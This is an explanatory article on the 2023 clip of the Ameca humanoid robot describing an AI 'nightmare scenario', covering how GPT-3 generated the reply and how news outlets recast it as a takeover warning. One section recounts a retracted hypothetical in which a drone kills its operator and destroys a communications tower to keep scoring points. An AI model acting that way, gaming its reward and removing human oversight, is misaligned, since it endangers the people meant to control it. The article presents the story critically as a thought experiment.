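# The Ameca robot's "nightmare scenario" answer and its reporting as a warning of AI takeover

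## What Ameca was asked and what it answered

Ameca is a humanoid robot with an expressive rubber face. Engineered Arts, a company in Falmouth, Cornwall, builds it to talk with people. Around 1 June 2023, an Ameca was on display at a robotics conference in London, where someone asked it to imagine a nightmare scenario with artificial intelligence. Its spoken answer described robots controlling people without their knowledge. News outlets in several countries shared a clip of the answer, and some presented it as a robot's warning of AI takeover, a future in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive control over the world.

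The exchange consisted of two questions and two answers. *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (Taylor, 2023) gave the fullest wording of the first question, a request for a "nightmare scenario" in which highly intelligent machines "might present a danger to people". Ameca described "the most nightmare scenario I can imagine" as a world where robots have grown powerful enough to "control or manipulate humans without their knowledge". It said this could lead to "an oppressive society" where individual rights are no longer respected. The questioner then asked whether we were in danger of that now. Ameca replied "Not yet", and added that it is important to know the risks of AI and robotics and that "we should take steps now" towards responsible use to avoid bad consequences later.

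The two replies total about ninety words, and their wording is nearly identical in the outlets that printed them in full, including NTD's *Newly Developed Humanoid Robot Warns About AI Creating ‘Oppressive Society’* (2023) and the online magazine Global Comment. Of these outlets, only Global Comment reports that Ameca also said these technologies can improve people's lives if people use them responsibly. The magazine may have had a longer recording, or it may only have been spelling out what "responsibly" implies.

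Reports of the first question differ more. In NTD's version the questioner asked for a "likely" nightmare scenario, and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported the question as a request for the robot's opinion of artificial intelligence. The word "likely" makes the question a request for a forecast rather than an imagined story. Taylor's version is the most believable, partly because it quotes more of the question, and partly because the reply begins with what "I can imagine", which would be an odd way to answer a question about likelihood.

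### The robot and the conference

Engineered Arts, which Will Jackson founded in 2004, announced Ameca on 3 December 2021, ahead of the CES trade show in Las Vegas. In the launch text, the company promised a "non-threatening, gender-neutral" machine (Engineered Arts, 2021). Its sales page, *A platform of the future*, presents the robot as a platform on which other people can develop AI, since the company supplies the body and leaves most of the intelligence to its customers. The page also offers Ameca as an attraction, for sale or for hire by the event.

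Most of the robots had gone to museums and research institutions by the time of the London conference, according to The Star's *What’s new in robots?* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) report from the exhibition floor. Jackson told AP that the company was interested in "conversation, storytelling, entertainment". *Humanoid robots best suited for interaction and not chores, says robotics pioneer* (Marshall, 2023) reports the business case he made for this at the conference. He argued that building a human-shaped robot to unload a dishwasher makes no commercial sense, because the task is technically very hard and worth little money, but that building one to talk to people does. He also described plans for a chess-playing robot that would lose most of its games, because the fun is in taking part.

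Ameca cannot walk, and the sales page expresses only the hope that "one day Ameca will walk". The full-size model can gesture with its motorised arms but cannot move around on its own. There is also a desktop model, which Engineered Arts' *Express, Emote, Impress* recommends for conversations that need no arm, hand or torso movements. None of the reports on the London exchange makes clear which model gave the answer.

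Ameca's words came from another company's software, which AP identified as GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, given everything before it. It learns what is likely from a very large amount of human writing. Jackson told Taylor in an email that the model processes what it receives and assembles "a sentence that would make sense as an answer".

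The conference was the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), held at the ExCeL centre from 29 May to 2 June 2023. It was the fortieth ICRA and the first in the United Kingdom (*The 40th International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) 2023*, 2023). Imperial College London's *Imperial Robotics Forum at ICRA2023* (2023) lists more than 6,000 participants, 1,341 papers and 127 exhibitors. Ameca was in the exhibition, along with robot dogs and a University of Bonn system that let a person in a virtual-reality headset move chess pieces with robotic hands. So Ameca gave the nightmare answer as part of a demonstration, and no research group presented it as a finding.

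Kaspar Althoefer, the general chair, told AP that there was a lot of interest that year in combining robots with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He was thinking of people telling a robot what to do in ordinary words, without programming it. Ameca's exchange with its questioner was a simpler combination. The model wrote the words and the robot spoke them.

### The footage and the questioner

The clip seems to be news footage, though the evidence is thin. NTD's article of 4 June carried a picture of Ameca at the conference, dated 30 May and credited as a Reuters screenshot by way of The Epoch Times. A screenshot implies a Reuters video, but that video may not include the nightmare question, which someone else could have filmed on another day. The Reuters original has not turned up. None of these reports credits the recording to Engineered Arts, so the occasional description of the clip as a company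 video is so far unsupported, though the company may have posted a copy.

The other dates point to 1 June. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World and the Indian outlet Firstpost both posted the clip that day, TRT World with a caption dating the question to 1 June as well. Taylor, writing on 10 July, placed the exchange "last month", which fits June and excludes 30 May, but an article written that much later may have taken its date from the posts. AP's journalists were certainly with the robot on 30 May, because the agency's photograph of Ameca with visitors carries that date. The simplest explanation is that a news crew filmed the exchange on 30 May, the clip spread on 1 June, and TRT World mistook the second date for the first. This is a guess that the original video would confirm or rule out.

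Reports disagree about who asked the questions. According to NTD's article, it was a reporter. Al-Sibai (2023), in *Robot With Super Realistic Face Describes AI “Nightmare Scenario”*, an article for the technology site Futurism, attributed both questions to the chief executive of Engineered Arts, naming him "Will Johnson". A text on the video-sharing site Dailymotion, *'World's most advanced' humanoid robot Ameca describes her 'nightmare' AI scenario* (2023), also attributes them to the chief executive but spells his name "Will Johson". According to El Cronista, scientists asked the questions at a conference in Japan.

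Two texts support the chief executive and one supports the reporter, but one of the first two probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third text. Both give the same wrong surname, name the software as ChatGPT, and call the event a "Conference on Robotics and Automation symposium", an odd phrase for two writers to reach separately. If they are connected in this way, they count as one source.

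NTD's account is not much stronger. Its writer may have seen an agency's name on the picture and assumed that an agency reporter asked the question. Jackson was at the conference that week and could easily have prompted the robot for the cameras. The evidence leans slightly towards a reporter, mainly because the other version gives the executive's name incorrectly.

The exchange looks different depending on who asked the question. Jackson would have been asking as part of a showman's routine, knowing what the system handled well, while a reporter would have been trying to get a quotable line. In either case, a person chose the subject and introduced the word "nightmare".

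### The extinction statement of the same week

The dangers of AI were an obvious subject to ask about. On 30 May, the date on the Reuters screenshot, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included executives at Microsoft and Google, and AP's report from ICRA quoted the statement. Two months earlier, more than a thousand technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems.

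Global Comment's article on Ameca quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, as saying that nobody was blaming "GPT-4 or ChatGPT today" for the concerns in the statement, which aimed to deal with the risks before they happened. In the same article, David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said some researchers had been slow to speak in public because they did not want people to associate them with the idea that AI is conscious or does "anything magical". Ameca, a talking robot with a human face, was asked about the end of human control that same week, which created more or less the association they feared.

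### Reading the answer

Ameca's London answer gave what the request asked for. At the same conference, AP's reporter asked the robot for a poem, and after a few seconds it recited verses praising the Associated Press as "a beacon of truth in a world full of lies". Nobody reported the poem as the robot's own opinion of the news business. The nightmare scenario was produced the same way, with a person naming a theme and the software generating text to fit it. The theme has a lot to do with why people received the two answers differently.

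The answer is also hypothetical throughout. Its first sentence describes what "I can imagine", and the oppressive society "could" follow. It leaves out how robots might gain such power, who would have built them and when this might happen. Its one fairly specific idea is that the control would be hidden from the people under it, which puts the scene close to AI takeover in the sense given above. The outcome is milder than the one in the Center for AI Safety's sentence, however, because people in the imagined society have lost their rights but are still alive.

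Nothing in the ninety words expresses an aim of the robot's own. The robots in the nightmare are "they", while those who should take steps are "we", which most naturally refers to the people who make and regulate technology. A listener who knew only the text would probably guess that a person had written it, perhaps as the last paragraph of a newspaper column. Jackson told Taylor in July that language models have no "intentions either good or bad". Jackson sells the robot and has every reason to be reassuring, but on this narrow point nobody has to rely on the maker's word, because the text contains no threat or plan.

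The advice at the end takes up about forty words, nearly half of the answer. It has the form of a warning, and a human speaker who said the same thing on a conference stage would be warning the audience, so NTD's headline had some basis for calling it one. But the warning was a very ordinary one. Hendrycks was taking the same position that week, "not yet" followed by a call to act early, and by mid-2023 a great many people had written something similar.

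"Not yet" is also the only part of the exchange that resembles a prediction, because it leaves open the possibility that the danger will come. Global Comment also quotes a remark on the same subject that an Ameca robot made on an earlier day: "There's no need to worry, robots will never take over the world." There, "we" meant the robots, who were here "to help and serve humans". The magazine gives neither its date nor the question that prompted it, so the two remarks can be compared only loosely.

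## How the robot produced the answer

The remark that robots "will never take over the world" comes from a video that Engineered Arts posted in September 2022, about nine months before the London conference. The company's caption to the video, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ameca conversation using GPT 3* (2022), is the clearest account of how Ameca holds a conversation. According to the caption, speech-recognition software sends its output to GPT-3, and GPT-3's output goes to an online service that generates the voice.

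### From the microphone to the lips

A microphone picks up the question, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The robot's software combines that text with a standing description of Ameca to form the prompt, which goes over the internet to GPT-3. GPT-3 returns a written answer. A text-to-speech service then turns the answer into speech and supplies timing data for visemes, the mouth shapes that go with particular speech sounds. The robot plays the speech and moves its lips to match.

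GPT-3 receives only a transcript, not the sound of a voice. Engineered Arts admitted in *Have we cracked AI?*, a page from July 2023, that speech recognition still had trouble with sarcasm and tone. If the London questioner asked about nightmares jokingly, the joking tone probably did not reach the model.

By April 2023 the company had named more of the software behind Ameca. *ChatGPT Gives Humanoid Robot Ability to Speak in Multiple Languages* (Evans, 2023) reported that a new demonstration used GPT-3 for conversation and translation, software from the translation company DeepL to detect the language, and Amazon's Polly voices for speech. The team had also tried GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, but it took much longer to answer and made Ameca seem less responsive. Delay matters more for a robot than for a chatbot on a screen, because a robot that pauses in silence looks broken. Jackson told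 Taylor that even GPT-3 needed about two seconds. Ameca therefore probably spoke in London with an older and weaker model than the best one on the market.

The model is the best-documented part of the London system, because AP and Jackson both named GPT-3. Futurism named ChatGPT, which is possible because the company's July page lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT as models that its robots support. But reporters also used the names loosely; Evans, for example, wrote of "Chat GPT-3", which was never a product.

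The rest is inference from other demonstrations. No source identifies the speech-recognition software or the voice that Ameca used at ICRA, or gives the text of its standing description. The July page names OpenAI's Whisper as the company's favourite for speech recognition, so Whisper is a reasonable guess. DeepL was probably unnecessary, because the exchange was in English.

The clip alone could not rule out that a human was speaking through the robot. Engineered Arts offers software called TinMan that lets a person do this remotely, and the company tells visitors to its page that they may have had such a conversation without realising it. Nothing suggests that this happened in London, and AP's identification of GPT-3 counts against it.

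### The persona description

The 2022 caption says that nothing in the video is "pre scripted" and also that the model received "a basic prompt describing Ameca". These statements are compatible because the model generated its answers by processing each question together with a description someone had written. That description is the main reason the model replies in the first person as a robot. With a different description, the same model would answer as a tax lawyer or a teenager.

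Engineered Arts has not published the text it used in 2022 or 2023, but its later documentation suggests what form it took. On robots that customers received or upgraded before February 2025, they set up a persona by editing files in a folder called "Chat_Personalities", according to *Configuring Personas (Legacy)*. For its current software, the company recommends a "main prompt" in plain language, with headings such as personality, goals and boundaries. The software can merge this with a default prompt that covers operating as a physical robot. An operator could make Ameca gloomier just by rewriting the main prompt.

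The persona description does not fully determine what Ameca says. Its 2022 statement that robots are here to help and serve sounds like it came from such a description, but in London Ameca no longer spoke on behalf of robots. Perhaps the company had rewritten the description in between, or the wording of the question had more influence on the answer.

### Choosing the words

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each piece of text that the model adds is a token, which is a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

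P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The prompt appears in every factor, so changing one word of the question can change all of them.

Suppose an answer has reached the words "a world where". This table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the chance that "robots control" comes next, counting each word as one token.

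| The question mentions | P("robots") | P("control" after "robots") | P("robots control") |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither AI nor a nightmare scenario | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| a nightmare scenario only | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| AI only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| a nightmare scenario and AI | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |

In this example, "AI" makes "robots" a likely subject, and "nightmare scenario" makes "control" a likely verb. With both in the question, the chance of the phrase "robots control" rises from one in a thousand to about one in eight. A persona description would also make "robots" a more likely subject, because it presents the speaker as a robot. Once "robots control" is in the text, the later tokens depend on it too, so an "oppressive society" a sentence later is not very surprising.

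The formula also gives a reason not to read much into the exact wording. Ameca's first reply was about fifty tokens long. If each token had a probability of one half, that exact sequence would come up about once in a quadrillion attempts. The London reply was sampled from a huge number of possible replies, and nearly all the likely ones would have described some sort of AI nightmare. It may have been partly chance that this one described robots secretly manipulating people rather than starting a war.

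### Why the answer was so measured

Training to predict the next token of web text only partly explains the answer's tidy, responsible tone. A model with only that training may continue a question with more questions, or with an argument from a forum. OpenAI addressed this with instruction tuning, further training that makes a model more likely to follow requests.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method, which OpenAI's researchers used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. People then ranked the model's outputs from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train it further. The raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175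 billion. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

Tuning changes the probabilities in the formula. Raters might compare three replies to a nightmare question: a refusal, a gleeful account of a massacre, and a reply that names a danger and then recommends care. They would usually prefer the last, because it answers the question and offends nobody. After many such rankings, the model would give similar replies a higher probability. This would explain the London exchange, in which the robot's two answers together name a danger and then recommend care.

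That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Ameca. Newspaper columnists write in the same pattern, so a model could also have learned it from ordinary web text. Ameca probably used a tuned model, since OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all its customers in January 2022, but customers could still choose the older GPT-3, as Fortune (2022) reported.

### Ameca's answers to other questions

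Charles wrote in *Good News! An Advanced Humanoid Robot* that Ameca's September 2022 promise about never taking over the world answered a question about a book on a table. The book was about robots, but Charles pointed out that the researcher had not mentioned worrying.

In the same video, an engineer asked for a poem about humanoid robots. Tangermann quoted it in *They Put GPT-3 Into That Robot With Creepily Realistic Facial Expressions*. In the poem, "some think that we'll take over and that humanity will end", but the robots "just want to help out".

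Takeover came up twice in one short video without anyone asking about it. People who write about robots very often write about takeover, and a persona description that makes the speaker a robot leads a language model to draw on those associations. This is a simpler explanation than the preoccupation we might infer if a person kept returning to the subject. A speech-recognition error might also explain the odd reply about the book.

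If Ameca's answers were forecasts, they would conflict. It said "never" in 2022 and later "not yet" in London. Inquirer Technology's *The world’s most advanced robot, Ameca, sees a bright future* (August 2023) reported a reply about the next hundred years, in which Ameca said it expected humanity to be "in a much better place". In the same article, Ameca said robots should have rights "just like humans", which is hard to reconcile with its 2022 statement about being here to serve.

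At Bloomberg's technology summit in May 2024, the interviewer asked whether humans should fear Ameca. It answered that robots and people can "collaborate and coexist beneficially", Quartz reported. About a month later, on a marketing panel in London, Ameca said its "biggest concern" was that people might misuse or misunderstand AI, and it called for ethical guidelines and regulation, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Ameca* (2024). Like the nightmare answer, this reply named a hazard and then gave sensible advice. The replies show how easily a robot of the same name can reassure one audience and warn another. Engineered Arts may have changed the model and the persona description by 2024, so the replies do not show one unchanged system contradicting itself.

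Ameca's statements about its own life are even less reliable. In the 2022 video it said it was "feeling a bit down" after a tough week. In spring 2023 it said its saddest day was when it realised it would never feel love. That August, Jackson asked about the scariest moment of its life, and Ameca said it had seen a ghost in its bedroom "when I was a kid". In January 2024, Science Times (2024) quoted it as saying "I do not have subjective experiences". Ameca had no childhood, so the ghost story is false, yet the system told it in the same fluent first person as everything else. Anyone who dismisses that story but takes the nightmare answer as a sincere fear needs a reason to treat them differently.

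Jackson said of the system in Business Insider's *An advanced humanoid robot says it can simulate dreams* (2023), "it is not sentient, it has no long-term memory", and added, "Next time will be the first time". If that is right, a new conversation starts from the persona description, and Ameca has no record of earlier answers that could keep new ones consistent. Jackson's statement about sentience is an opinion on a hard question, but he is in a good position to know about the system's memory because his company built the product.

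### From one answer to a belief

Even without memory, the model could have had a view about AI. GPT-3's parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, and they could store a lasting tendency to treat AI as dangerous, much as a person with amnesia may keep their political views. If so, the London question brought out a tendency the model already had, which should also appear when people repeat or reword the question. Researchers have now run tests of this kind on many newer models.

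In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question similar to the one Ameca answered. Each model had to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk repeated the question five times at each reasoning setting a model offered. The median estimate was 10%, and 88% of the answers at default settings named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

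A single answer had a reliability of 0.54, meaning that only a little over half of the variation between answers reflected differences between the models and their settings. The rest arose because the same model, with the same settings, gave different answers when asked again. Averaging five answers raised the reliability to 0.85. The reliability of single answers was low partly because the models were so similar, which made random variation a larger share of the total.

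Kauk used only one wording of the question, so the study does not measure how wording affects the answer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier research that measured this effect for political statements. In some experiments, paraphrasing alone reversed a model's answer, although larger models were generally more consistent.

The task a model is doing can affect its answer more than the wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They presented the same choices with no context, or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered its preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing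 did so in 10%.

In another experiment, the researchers used the models' choices among fifty outcomes to estimate how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest trade rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so the models had at least some stable preferences.

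Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, because earlier studies had shown that assigning a persona reliably shifts the values a model expresses. Ameca's model very probably had a persona description, and it was answering a leading question in front of an audience.

There is good evidence that newer models are steadier than GPT-3 was. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of twenty units of a game currency or nothing. They varied the sure amount and repeated each choice fifty times. Across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, later generations were generally more consistent, both when the researchers repeated a question and when they changed its format. Of the four leading 2026 models they tested more widely, three barely reacted to rewording, but Claude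 Opus 5's choices shifted noticeably.

But the researchers' explanation limits how far this result applies to a question like the one in London. They found that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value of each option, and a nightmare scenario has no expected value to calculate. Similarly, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most stable beliefs of 11 of its 12 instruction-tuned models concerned the locations of cities, which also have right answers. Trhlik and colleagues found the most movement on subjective matters.

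Kauk's results are the best counterexample, because the future of AI is a very open question and the newer models in the study agreed on it more closely than the older ones. But models can also agree because they reliably repeat a common human opinion. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk considers it unlikely that their estimates are independent judgments. Kauk also cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs".

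A test on Ameca could be simple. Researchers would put the London question to the same model a hundred times, then replace "nightmare" with "likely" or "best", and then remove the persona description. They could also argue with the answers to see whether the model abandoned them. If secret control by robots kept coming up in all these conditions, there would be a case for calling it the model's own view, or at least a stable habit. If it disappeared along with the word "nightmare", the answer would be mostly a result of how the question was worded. The single answer in the clip is equally consistent with both outcomes.

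## How the answer was reported as a warning

The first captions on the clip made clear that the robot was making something up or answering a request. On 1 June 2023 Firstpost posted it with the line "Humanoid robot 'imagines' nightmare AI scenario", and TRT World explained that someone had asked Ameca what such a scenario would look like. On 4 June NTD published the same answer under a headline in which the robot "warns" about an oppressive society, and within days other outlets were describing the robot as frightened.

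The portrayal of Ameca as frightened seems to have come from the Daily Mail. The newspaper's original page has not been found, so its headline is unknown, but three copies or rewrites of the text have been. Asume Tech's *World’s Most Advanced AI Robot Raises Alarm on Terrifying AI Nightmare Scenario* (2023), a blog post of 8 June, credits the Daily Mail as its source. The text on Dailymotion and VOI's *Ameca Smart Robot Warns Bad Dream Scenarios About Artificial Intelligence*, from an Indonesian news site, name no newspaper, but both closely match the blog post. All three open by saying that human experts are worried about AI and that robots now seem to be scared too.

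El Cronista came closest to presenting the answer as a forecast, with a subheading about Ameca's "escalofriante predicción" (chilling prediction). The table lists these reports by date, with undated ones last.

| Date in 2023 | Report | Words for the answer | First question | "Not yet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Firstpost | "imagines" | not in the caption | not in the caption |
| 1 June | TRT World | "was asked" | in the caption | not in the caption |
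| 4 June | NTD | "warns" | kept, with the word "likely" | kept |
| by 6 June | Al-Sibai | "describes" | kept | kept |
| 8 June | Asume Tech | "raises alarm" | missing | kept, as a "relief" |
| 11 June | Dailymotion | "absolutely terrifying" | kept | missing |
| 10 July | Taylor | "was asked to imagine" | kept | kept |
| undated | VOI | "warns" | kept | late in the article |
| undated | El Cronista | "chilling prediction" | a request for an opinion | a plain no |

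### What the writers changed

The outlets that quoted the nightmare sentence did so accurately, allowing for translation, but changed the text around it. Asume Tech's post leaves out the request for a nightmare scenario, so the alarm seems to be the robot's own idea. The post says the scenario was terrifying and that Ameca thinks we are "not yet" in danger of it, but doesn't mention that it involved robots secretly controlling people.

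El Cronista kept "I can imagine" in the quotation but presented the answer as a prediction. It introduced the answer as what Ameca believes the worst nightmare "will be", and a subheading asks whether robots will control the world. The change to "Not yet" matters less than it seems to, because in El Cronista's version the second question is whether AI could threaten civilisation soon, and "no" would mean about the same thing. The media company Valuetainment changed the question to whether the scenario was currently happening, which makes "Not yet" sound as if it is coming.

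The largest addition to Ameca's answer was fear. The answer's ninety words mention no feelings, but the Daily Mail wrote that "even robots are scared" and suggested that Ameca might be the first robot "to sound the alarm". Dailymotion and VOI also describe people as shocked by the answer, but the only reactions VOI quotes are comments on social media. One commenter was impressed that generative AI could come up with such a scenario. Another asked, "What if we are already under pressure from a covert AI?" That commenter could not settle the question by observation, because the control in Ameca's scenario is hidden.

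"Not yet" had less effect mainly because of where it appeared. VOI's article places it after a passage on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and begins the next sentence by reporting that Ameca "warned". Dailymotion's text, which accompanies a video, ends before "Not yet"; whoever posted it may have pasted in only the first half of the article.

Al-Sibai kept both questions and recognised the exchange as "pretty textbook ChatGPT", adding that one could imagine the chatbot putting nearly the same response on a screen. Her article also has "Be afraid" under its headline and calls the answer the most alarming that Futurism had yet heard from Ameca. The tone is playful, and a hurried reader could take the answer as either typical chatbot output or a warning. Taylor placed the exchange after Jackson's explanation that language models have no emotions, so her readers already knew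 something about how the robot produces its answers when they reached it.

### Copied mistakes

Mistakes in the reports suggest that most of the writers were working from one another rather than confirming the story independently. The most useful evidence is Will Jackson's surname, which appears as "Johnson" in Al-Sibai's article and in those by VOI and Science Times. Dailymotion's "Johson" looks like a typing error for "Johnson", so a writer who saw it could have corrected the spelling and still had the wrong surname. Checking the company's website would have caught both errors.

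The copying is explicit in a Science Times article of 6 June, which named Futurism as a source. It also credited Yahoo! News with saying that this might be Ameca's most alarming response so far, which is a rewording of Al-Sibai's remark. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so Science Times was probably citing the same article under two names. The Science Times article also ends with Al-Sibai's thought that hearing about such a future is better than experiencing it.

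The name "ChatGPT" is weaker evidence. AP's article identified the software as GPT-3, but an AP social media post of 4 June, which Valuetainment embedded, described Ameca as a robot "who uses OpenAI's ChatGPT". Several writers could have taken the name from that post, or used it because it was well known. Science Times wrote "ChatGPT-3", apparently a blend of the two names.

Valuetainment's article draws on a different source, NTD's report. It repeats NTD's account of a reporter asking Ameca to "detail" a nightmare scenario, and it ends with the same passage from an Epoch Times interview with Jay Obernolte, a US congressman, about surveillance in China. Endtime, a website about biblical prophecy, also reposted NTD's headline and opening.

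Only El Cronista wrongly placed the conference in Japan. ICRA's 2024 meeting was in Yokohama, so the writer may have looked up the conference and found the following year's host, though this is a guess. El Cronista also prints, as a direct quotation, the extra remark that Global Comment reported about these technologies improving lives if people use them responsibly. The two outlets are unlikely to have invented the same remark separately. They may have had a longer recording or followed another article that neither names. If there was a longer recording, the clip that everyone else used left out the most hopeful part of the answer.

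All these articles therefore rely on perhaps three accounts of the exchange, apart from the clip itself. Only Taylor reports contacting Jackson, who told her that GPT-3 had "never shown the slightest hint of agency or sentience". She had emailed him about a supposed eye-roll in Geneva, but his reply applies equally well to the London answer.

### The Daily Mail's earlier, reassuring robot

Nine months before the nightmare story, the Daily Mail had reported Ameca's reassurance that robots would never take over the world. The article survives as a repost by the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News, *'Robots will never take over the world', World's most advanced robot reassures*, which credits the newspaper. It begins with films in which robots take over, then presents Ameca's reassurance without the question that prompted it. Charles noticed that the question was about a book.

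The reassuring article left out the question, as some of the frightening ones did, and presented the reply as the robot's position on AI takeover. A simple preference for bad news therefore doesn't easily explain the 2023 coverage. Journalists seem to have wanted a robot with an opinion about takeover, whether reassuring or frightening.

The 2022 article also included Engineered Arts' explanation of the demonstration, which covered GPT-3, the voice software and the prompt describing Ameca. The explanation gave readers who reached it most of what they needed to see where the promise came from, but it appeared several paragraphs after the statement that the robot "has reassured" people, and the article didn't connect the two. All three 2023 copies leave out the prompt, and only Dailymotion's and VOI's mention ChatGPT. VOI's version, the fullest, cites Ameca's earlier answer about its saddest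 day as a sign that the robot had been frightening before. It doesn't mention the promise, which would have made the robot's new fear much harder to believe.

### The drone that killed its operator

NTD went directly from "Ameca's warning" to a story about a military drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. In his account, a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

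No such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and he said the Air Force had never run it. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had happened.

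NTD published its article two days after the notice and did not include the correction. Its writer may have only partly understood the correction, because NTD introduced the story as "a simulated thought experiment by the American military". That phrase combines Hamilton's first version with his second, and it is wrong about both the simulation and the military. NTD also dated the talk to "Friday", which would have been 2 June, the day of the correction. The summit took place on 23 and 24 May, according to *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023).

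NTD's report put an imagined drone next to an imagined society of robots, and the drone looked like a test result that supported the robot's answer. Hamilton still defended the idea behind his story, saying nobody would need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome", and he may well be right. A thought experiment can be a good argument, but readers weigh an argument differently from a report of something that happened, and NTD's readers had no way to know that the drone story was a thought experiment.

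### Later headlines

Journalists kept reporting Ameca's statements about the future after interest in the clip had faded. In August 2023 Inquirer Technology ran an optimistic version, reporting that the robot "sees a bright future", but the writer concluded that Ameca and similar machines are not sophisticated enough to be conscious like humans.

An undated article in El Cronista is about a conversation between Ameca and Gareth Edwards, the director of *Godzilla* and *Rogue One*. Ameca asked whether he thought AI would make humanity as we know it disappear. Edwards said he did not know and asked what its plan was. The robot laughed and said he had dodged the question. El Cronista called Ameca's question the one that caused "terror global", but the only reaction it reports is that the people present, including Edwards, were surprised.

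In June 2024 Mobile Marketing Magazine ran the headline that Ameca "raises concerns over AI misuse". Ameca was speaking on a panel at a conference held by Intuit Mailchimp, which sells email marketing. Ameca also told the audience that email "is far from dead" and called it one of the most effective ways to reach customers. Most readers would suspect that the hosts' question or the robot's instructions influenced that answer. The concern about misuse, which the magazine chose for its headline, deserves the same suspicion because it came from the same system in front of the same audience.

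### Whether the headlines were right anyway

Informed people were afraid of losing control to AI, so a defender of the headlines could call these objections pedantic. Some expressed the fear in nearly the same words. LBC's *Humans could be controlled by robots, AI firm’s founder warns* (2023) reports a BBC interview with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, on 14 May, about two weeks before the conference. Mostaque said that in the worst case, AI spreads and "basically it controls humanity".

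LBC's headline was rather loose, because it referred to robots when Mostaque was talking about software agents moving across the internet. He had also described a worst case, but he thought AI would probably find humans a bit boring and say goodbye. Journalists make what people tell them more dramatic too, so some of the changes to Ameca's answer are ordinary headline writing.

But Mostaque was in a position to give a warning. He ran a company that built AI systems, and he based his worst case on the possibility that "a million things" might replicate themselves. An interviewer could have pressed him on that reason or asked whether his business interests affected his view. Ameca could also have produced a reason if asked, but it would have been more generated text, with no experience behind it that a reporter could check.

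The researchers who feared an AI takeover in 2023 did not base that fear on systems like Ameca's. Dan Hendrycks had said that the concern was not about the chatbots of the day. David Krueger, also quoted in Global Comment's article, saw "a lot of different ways for things to go badly". He said that historically the most controversial risk was extinction caused by AI systems that get out of control.

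Researchers still give such warnings, and they can take the danger of robots seriously while being careful about what a particular robot has done. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) begins with a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez, who leads technical AI governance work at the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford, then tells readers that the robot had a pre-mapped route, a lane to itself and a human support crew following behind.

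The claims "Ameca fears an AI takeover" and "an AI takeover is a real danger" could each be true without the other. The worst of the 2023 reports asserted the first without evidence and let readers treat it as support for the second. The robot's answer does not strengthen Hendrycks and Krueger's case, though the danger may be as great as they believed.

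## What the robot's face and voice added

The London answer would probably have gone unnoticed if it had appeared in a chat window. Al-Sibai wrote that it looked like science fiction because it came from "the silicon lips of a humanoid robot". Text on a screen has no obvious speaker and gives a news site little to show. Ameca had a voice and a moving face, and people looked for feelings in that face.

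Al-Sibai and the Daily Mail described Ameca's expression differently, though both writers appear to have watched the same footage. Al-Sibai described "an uncanny annoyed look" before the answer began, while the Daily Mail text on Dailymotion describes "an eerily lifelike look of concern" as Ameca spoke the sentence about an oppressive society. Ameca's software probably controlled the face differently at those two moments, so both descriptions may be fair.

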